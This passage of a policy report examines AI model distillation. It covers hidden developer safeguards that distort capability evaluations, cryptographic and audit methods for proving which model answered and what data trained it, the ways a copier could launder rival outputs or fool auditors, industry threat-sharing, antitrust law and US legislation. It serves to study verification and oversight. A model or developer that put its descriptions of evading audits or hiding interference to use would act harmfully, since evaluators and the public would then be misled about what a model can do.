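Auditors also need to know whether a defence is affecting their measurements of a model. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, objects that hidden limits prevent evaluators from telling a model's failure from its developer's interference.

The difficulty is easy to express. Let p be the share of tasks that a model could pass and i the share in which a hidden limit makes it fail, and suppose the limit affects easy and hard tasks alike:

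Observed success = p × (1 − i)

A model that can pass 60% of the tasks and faces no interference scores 60%. A model that can pass 75% but faces interference in a fifth of them also scores 60%, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The evaluator has one measurement and two unknowns, and running more tasks of the same kind will only make the 60% figure more precise.

The objection is especially strong for the safeguard that Anthropic first hid in Claude Fable 5, because evaluators use tasks about building language models to judge whether AI is starting to speed up its own development. While the safeguard was hidden, they could have reported that the model was less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was. With a visible safeguard, they know which results to set aside, though they still don't learn how the model would have done without it.

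Developers can give evaluators they trust versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic does this for those who test its models' hacking skills, so that the tests measure what the models can do. University researchers who buy ordinary access don't get these versions. Even a trusted evaluator has to take the developer's word that the model it tested differs from the one customers use only in the declared safeguards.

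### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can now replace some of that faith. In November 2026 Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help to check compliance with agreements to slow AI development. The method works in four steps:

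1. The developer commits to a model. It publishes a short value calculated from all the weights, which does not reveal them but would no longer fit if any of them changed.
2. The model answers a request in the usual way.
3. The developer's software produces a proof that the committed weights lead from this request to this answer.
4. The customer or auditor checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

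*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes around 72 times as much chip time as running the model alone, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

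At that price a developer could not prove every answer, but it could prove a random sample. Suppose it handles 10 million requests a day and secretly alters the model for 0.03% of them, or 3,000. An auditor picks one request in 1,000, after the developer has answered and recorded it:

Extra chip time = 72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2%

Chance of picking at least one altered answer in a day = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

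The developer could not produce a valid proof for an answer that came from changed weights or from interference with the model's internal activity. But an extra instruction slipped into the prompt would go undetected unless the proof also covered the whole prompt.

FlashProve is not yet ready to settle disputes. Its team does not promise that the paper, the computer-checked formal description and the working code all match. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a system from Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026 with $20 million, can handle only 16,000 tokens at a time and requires some of the model's calculations to use whole numbers. The same article cites an earlier method that took 150 seconds per token on a single processor core, for a model with 8 billion weights. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one AI chip and 24 cores, so progress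 has been quick even allowing for the better hardware.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) check samples of the calculation instead of proving all of it, which avoids most of the work but gives less certainty. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, says that current methods can prove which version of a model is running and that such proof is commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want this proof, because it would also reveal an insider who tampered with a model.

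### Sealed rooms and chip records

A proof about one answer cannot show what a company trained on. For that, an inspector has to examine the data, and a sealed computing environment is meant to allow this without letting any person read it. Two developers who want to know whether one has copied the other could proceed like this:

1. Both inspect a short program that searches for shared passages, and agree on the exact version.
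2. They install it on a computer with no network connection, in a room that both guard.
3. The first company loads a record of its model's answers, and the second loads its training data.
4. The program compares them and releases one agreed result, such as whether it found more than 1,000 matches.
5. Both watch while someone destroys the storage.

The result has to be small, and the number of runs has to be fixed in advance. If the first company could rerun the program with different records, it could load one document at a time and learn which ones its rival had used.

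Each company may also suspect the computer itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes separating the powerful machines that repeat calculations from small, simple devices that compare results and control what information leaves the room. Each side has to secure only its own small devices, so rivals don't have to agree on an AI chip manufacturer that both trust, which would be difficult for an American and a Chinese company. A companion piece, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, takes its title from this idea.

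The same proposal covers records of chip use. Devices on a data centre's network cables would record what goes in and out. The developer would commit to these records as they accumulate, and inspectors would later pick some at random and repeat the calculations in a sealed room. Inspectors could then tell whether chips were training a model or serving customers, and which model they were running. Nobody has shown that the proposal works across a leading developer's data centres.

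Simple totals would be much easier to collect, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that they reveal little about whether a company is keeping its promises. They would be almost useless against distillation. A developer might train a large model on 20 trillion tokens, while a million copied exchanges contain 10 billion:

10 billion ÷ 20 trillion = 0.05%

Training on each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the copied material would add about 0.05% to the total. A developer could hide that in the normal variation between training runs.

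### Proof of training data

A more direct approach is for the developer to keep a log of its training that an auditor can test. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set out this idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* in 2023. In outline:

1. The developer divides the training run into segments. At the end of each one it saves the model's weights, the data it used, in order, and the settings.
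2. It calculates a hash of each saved file and gives the hashes to the auditor straight away. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
3. After training, the auditor chooses some segments at random, and the developer opens those files in a sealed environment.
4. The auditor checks the files against the hashes, loads the weights from the start of a segment and repeats the training on the recorded data.
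5. If the result matches the weights saved at the end, the recorded data really did produce that part of the model.

Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the developer has lied about the data in 50 of them. The chance that the auditor catches at least one lie after testing n segments is about

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a developer trained on a rival's answers in 5% of the segments of a training run, an auditor who repeats 59 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For a run of 1,000 segments that cost $300 million, the audit would cost $17.7 million, or 5.9% of the original training. But a copier would probably add the rival's answers near the end, perhaps in a single segment, which 59 random tests would have only a 5.9% chance of finding. The auditor should therefore rerun the whole final stage and test a random sample of the earlier segments.

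The method has technical weaknesses. Chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the last digits, so a repeated segment never matches perfectly. The auditor has to accept small differences, and a cheater can try to hide changes within that margin. The log must also belong to the model that customers use, and a proof such as FlashProve's would help show that it does. Cryptographic proofs of an entire training run could one day make the repetition unnecessary, but they are much less advanced than proofs of single answers.

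### Could a company prove that it did not copy?

A company can use a log to show that its model learned from certain data. To prove that none of the data came from a rival, it also has to show where all of it came from. Text in a public archive dated before the rival released its first model cannot be that model's output. If the company's own models generated some of the material, the auditor can rerun them and check whether they produce the same text. Recent web pages and purchased data are harder to trace, because someone else created them.

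The proven share would have to be extremely high. If a company accounted for 99% of 20 trillion tokens, the remaining 1% would be 200 billion tokens, enough for 20 data sets of a million copied exchanges each.

The alternative is to search the log for the rival's answers in a sealed environment. This catches a careless copier, but there are several ways to launder the material first:

| How the rival's knowledge arrives | What the auditor finds in the log | What the auditor would also need |
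|---|---|---|
| False accounts, answers unchanged | Passages that match the rival's records | Nothing more |
| A reseller that labels the answers as another model's | Matching passages with a false source | The reseller's records, to show who knew |
| Another model rewrites or translates the answers | Text that matches nothing | The original answers and a rerun of the rewriting |
| An open model that had learned from the rival | Genuine output of the open model | That model's own training log |
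| The rival's model only graded the student's work | Scores without any text | Proof of which model gave the scores |

A reseller can make the log wrong without the buyer's help. Some proxy services apparently mislabel what they sell, so a company could buy what it believes are an open model's answers, record that source honestly, and unknowingly train on Claude's answers. A dishonest company could arrange the same mislabelling on purpose, and its log would look identical. A watermark in the original answers might still be detectable in the finished model, unless someone had removed it by paraphrasing them.

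A company could also launder a rival's answers internally. It could train a small, undeclared model on them, use that model to write new examples, and log those examples as its own synthetic data. The auditor would discover this only by asking for the small model's log too, and might not know the model existed without reliable records of every chip the company uses.

The accuser's evidence needs checking as well. A developer trying to incriminate a rival could add ordinary web pages to the record of its model's answers, and the search would then find matches in any training data. The accuser would therefore have to commit to its records as it makes them, just as the accused company commits to its log. Those records also contain customers' private conversations, which is another reason to compare them only in a sealed room.

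A company could therefore show that its model came from the logged data and that few passages in that data match the rival's answers, but this would not prove that it did not copy. Even such limited evidence might have helped Moonshot in July 2026, when the White House accused it of building Kimi K3 partly on Claude Fable 5. A log with dated hashes could have shown how much of K3's training took place before Fable 5 was available, and the auditor could have concentrated on the rest. Moonshot would have had to start the log before anyone accused it.

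### What an auditor would need to be told

Developers could disclose a covert defence to an auditor without revealing it to copiers. A sensible rule would require developers to disclose every defence that might change what the auditor measures, or that affects people who cannot object because they don't know about it.

| Defence | Why the auditor needs to know | What could stay secret from the public |
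|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | It can lower test scores and harm innocent customers | The classifier's rules |
| Decoys and altered answers | They can spoil test records and searches of training data | Where they appear |
| Shared seeds | Answers from separate test accounts look too similar | How the developer groups questions |
| Hidden markers | They collect information about users | Their format |
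| Secretly marked internal documents | They could identify employees who talk to the auditor | The marking method |

The last row matters because auditors rely on frank interviews. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who attributed the dismissal to contact with METR, and employees at other companies may now wonder what their own employer can trace.

Developers do not need to declare ordinary security measures in the same detail. An auditor does not need passwords or exact detection thresholds unless it is assessing security itself, and every extra secret it holds makes it more attractive to thieves.

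A developer cannot tell customers they were wrongly flagged without also alerting copiers. Declaring the defence to an auditor would partly solve this problem. The auditor could examine a random sample of 1,000 flagged requests and publish the share that looked innocent, accurate to within about three percentage points. Customers would then know how often flags are wrong, but not whether they had been wrongly flagged themselves. Someone would have to read those requests, so the developer would need customers' permission or a way to remove personal details first.

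A developer might leave a defence off the list. Random checks that require proof of which model answered could expose a secretly altered model. The auditor could also buy access under ordinary customers' names and compare the results with those from its official account. Neither method would reliably find a hidden marker that leaves the answers unchanged. The auditor would have to read the code to find one, as the users who found the marker in Claude Code did.

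## How far competitors cooperate against copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and staff, but they warn one another about copiers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026 that they had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta also belong to the forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) reports that neither xAI nor any start-up is a member.

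### What the companies can share

The companies have said little in public about what they exchange. CNAS describes four kinds of useful evidence: what is requested, who requests it, where the request comes from, and how the account is used over time. Pooling this evidence helps because a copier can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, so each company sees only part of the copying.

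Privacy law limits what AI developers can share with each other. The Stored Communications Act restricts American companies from disclosing their customers' messages and records. It lets a company disclose some of them to protect its rights or property, but lawyers are unsure whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. Contracts also limit sharing. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or a model's answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may be unable to see someone copying Claude through Amazon.

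CNAS therefore proposes sharing hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier, instead of the text itself. Its model is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that others can find and remove it. Between two AI developers, A and B, this could work as follows:

1. A notices 400 accounts sending the same prompt, with only the mathematics problem changed. It removes the problem and keeps the fixed wording.
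2. It calculates hashes of that wording and of the accounts' internet addresses, and sends them to the forum. It does not send the prompts or any names.
3. B calculates hashes of the wording and addresses in its own traffic and looks for matches.
4. B's staff examine the matching accounts and decide for themselves what to do.

Suppose B has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to the copier. The wording matches 60% of the copier's accounts and 0.05% of the others. The addresses match 50% of the copier's accounts and 1% of the others.

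| What matches | Copier's accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that belong to the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| Wording and address | 300 | 5 | 98% |

The 98% figure holds only if the two matches are independent. If many of the 500 innocent users are researchers who run a standard test through the same reseller as the copier, far more than five of them will match on both.

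Hashes have technical limits too. Changing one word of a text changes its hash, so the members need a method that recognises similar wording. Short items are also easy to work out from their hashes. The older internet address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in under five seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this, but not members who hold the key.

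Developers have cooperated less than CNAS proposes. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. By his account, members warn one another about copiers but do not compare their decoys or other hidden defences.

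### Why rivals can cooperate on this

A copier that learns from Claude can then also compete with GPT and Gemini. Just Security points out that when several American developers have comparable models, a copier may need access to only one of them. OpenAI therefore benefits when Anthropic blocks a copier. But the companies' interests are not identical. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot through their cloud businesses, and they profit from offering customers a wide choice.

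The information is also narrow. A rival learns almost nothing about Anthropic's training methods, prices or plans from the hash of a copier's prompt.

A free rider, a member that takes warnings but gives none, gains little. In the previous section, cheating stopped being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the cheater's loss at least equalled the gain. The same test shows how much harder it would be to agree on a slowdown. The figures are invented.

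| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share warnings about copiers | $0.1 million in staff time | $5 million in lost warnings | 2% |
| Pause development for three months | $500 million from a lead over rivals | $1 billion | 50% |

### What competition law allows

American competition law prohibits some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, whatever their purpose. Courts judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* expects narrow exchanges of security information to pass this test. But companies' lawyers have to assess each case, and official advice can take months, while copiers can replace a banned account almost immediately.

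The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They began consulting on a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and security. By August they had issued no guidance on such work.

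Cybersecurity offers a precedent: in 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress put similar protection into law. The 2015 law does not clearly cover distillation, because copiers misuse an ordinary service without needing malware or a break-in. New agency guidance alone would leave companies open to private lawsuits and claims under state law.

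A bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would extend the protection to AI. It covers theft and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threaten national security, as well as dangers such as biological weapons and AI that people cannot control. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. An article in Just Security argues that these conditions make abuse very unlikely, but it was written by staff of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

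### From warnings to a slowdown

The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay a model, provided they notify the Justice Department first. One reason to delay is to make copying harder. A developer can do this alone by offering a new model only to trusted partners at first, but that achieves little if a rival sells a similar model to everyone. However, courts may treat an agreement among competitors to hold back their products as automatically illegal because it limits output.

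Leading developers want to be able to make such agreements. On 31 August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Two weeks later, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI was asking Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break competition law.

AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption met strong suspicion. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against new competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026)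 call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

A slowdown could reduce danger and raise profits at the same time, so motive is a poor test of whether an agreement to slow down is anticompetitive. Whom the agreement restrains matters more. If the leaders delay only their own most advanced models, smaller companies get time to catch up, which a cartel would want to avoid. If they also restrict what others may build or buy, the agreement protects their position. Specialists disagree enough about this that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from anticompetitive cooperation, or whether safety agreements need special protection.

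The administration has thus encouraged the same companies to work together against copiers but opposed their joint bid to slow down. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company can take these measures by itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

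Cooperation against copying does little to make companies easier to inspect. Forum members can exchange warnings for years without learning how their rivals train models, and Anthropic still removed material from a report on its progress, including most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forum's methods would be easier to apply to warnings about dangerous incidents than to inspection. Like warnings about copying, these can be narrow, and a company that receives one gains little by keeping its own incidents secret, unless it fears the publicity.

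### Small and open-source developers

Copiers blocked by the forum's large members may turn to smaller developers, which get no warnings and have fewer staff to find false accounts. CNAS wants the forum to admit xAI and, for work on distillation, commercial resellers such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many developers and know who sent them. It also wants a government centre to publish advice for everyone else.

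Shared suspicions could also hurt small companies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose each of three developers has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a start-up, independently of the others:

Chance of losing all three services = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

If the other two automatically block every account that one developer reports, a single mistake is enough to block a start-up at all three. The chance is then at least 1%, or 10,000 times as high. The start-up might also never learn why, especially if the developers silently weakened their answers instead of closing its accounts. Each company therefore has good reason to investigate a match itself before acting on it. Doing so is also legally safer, because a joint refusal to serve a customer looks more like a boycott than a shared warning does.

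a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty already falls hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford a lawyer's analysis of every joint project. The investment firm wants legal protection to depend partly on market power. It invests in start-ups and would benefit from such a rule, but the rule would address the danger that an exemption meant for security ends up helping the largest companies most.

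### Washington's part

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused Chinese groups of copying and promised to help American companies, though progress has been uneven.

| Promise in the memorandum | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|
| Share information about copiers with companies | Three agencies published an advisory in September |
| Help companies coordinate their defences | No competition guidance on AI security by August |
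| Develop best practices with industry | A bill for official guidance appeared in October |
| Explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable | Supporters were still asking for sanctions in mid-November |

*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the policy research institute IAPS, criticises the memorandum for naming no specific penalties and ignoring the link between copying and chip exports. The administration had also planned a centre where government and industry would share information about AI threats. An official said in February that it had no timeline, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

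The main bill on penalties, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would require the government to identify foreign copiers and sellers of false accounts within 180 days and publish their names. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, and the president could freeze their assets. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million up to 2031.

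The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model-theft bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, but it has moved slowly since. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the model-theft bill.

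Critics of the bill mostly accept its aim but want a narrower text. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) asks for changes so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research. A report from Taiwan, 何's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), explains the main objection. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time, so a developer could widen the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. Critics would limit the law to systematic copying through deliberate account fraud, protect open-source and safety research, and require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

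IAPS notes that the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) also does not address the competition and privacy rules that discourage companies from sharing information. As introduced, the bill protected only "closed-source, American-owned" models, so it offered little to developers who publish their weights.

A separate bill would have NIST, the American standards agency, write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence. Johnson (2026) reported the bill on 22 October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China recommended sharing more threat information and making copying more costly, but these recommendations have no legal force.

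CNAS wants Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and asks the president to declare a national emergency over distillation. It explains that putting a company on the Entity List might still leave American developers free to answer its requests, because the Commerce Department does not treat answers sent over an API as a controlled export. An emergency order could directly ban developers from serving such companies. CNAS would start with the resellers and threaten the Chinese developers with full sanctions only if the distillation continued.

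*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by SCSP, another Washington think tank, likewise objects to deception and bypassing access controls, but not to distillation itself.

### Across the divide between the United States and China

Diplomacy between the United States and China has continued alongside accusations of copying. The Next Web noted that the memorandum appeared three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The next day, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about the copying. By September, American agencies were accusing six Chinese companies, and China was threatening countermeasures.

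The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi. He instead announced the six American companies' voluntary accord. Many proposals for common rules on copying also leave out China. The critics of H.R. 8283 want the United States to agree on norms with allies such as Britain, Japan, Canada and France, and the House committees also recommend working with allies. Such rules could make it harder for resellers to move between countries, but they would not commit any Chinese developer to stop copying.

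Opinions in China differ. A week after the three companies' cooperation became known, Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in a commentary on it that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", according to CNAS. If the Chinese government wanted its companies to become independent, it could accept limits on copying for that reason.

A narrow agreement would be easier to check than a general ban on distillation. Chinese developers could promise not to use false accounts or forward their customers' requests to American models. In return, American developers could offer some lawful access and stop using undisclosed markers in software. American companies would be able to detect many violations from their own records, without inspecting training runs in China. But they might miss well-hidden accounts, and Chinese companies would need outside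 experts to check the software for markers.

### Whether firm defences help or hinder agreement

Strong defences make an agreement easier to enforce because they reduce the gain from breaking it. In the earlier example of two developers who agreed not to copy each other, inspectors needed an 80% chance of catching a cheater. If better defences halve the gain from cheating, a 40% chance is enough. A neutral auditor could reach that by examining a list of data sources, without seeing the data itself. The agreement would also be worth less to each side, perhaps $25 million instead of $50 million, but still well above the $5 million of harm from this lighter inspection.

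Defences could also give American developers more room to slow down. Meserole testified that their lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. A three-month pause would use up at most a quarter of the old lead, but at least half of the new one.

Threatened penalties can help too, if the other side can avoid them by changing its conduct. Just Security makes this case for H.R. 8283, which allows but does not require the president to impose sanctions. The government could withhold sanctions if Chinese developers closed their false accounts and made verifiable commitments.

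Some American supporters of joint defences against copying want to rebuild the American lead, and a Chinese official could reasonably see a slowdown that depends on that lead as a plan to keep China behind. The House committees also object to Chinese open models because American businesses may become dependent on them, a concern that would remain even if all copying stopped. A Chinese developer that expects sanctions whether or not it copies has little reason to give up a useful source of training material.

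Much therefore depends on whether American companies and officials limit their defences to conduct that a rival can stop, and state openly what it is. Chinese companies cannot change their behaviour in response to a hidden marker or a secret list of suspects.
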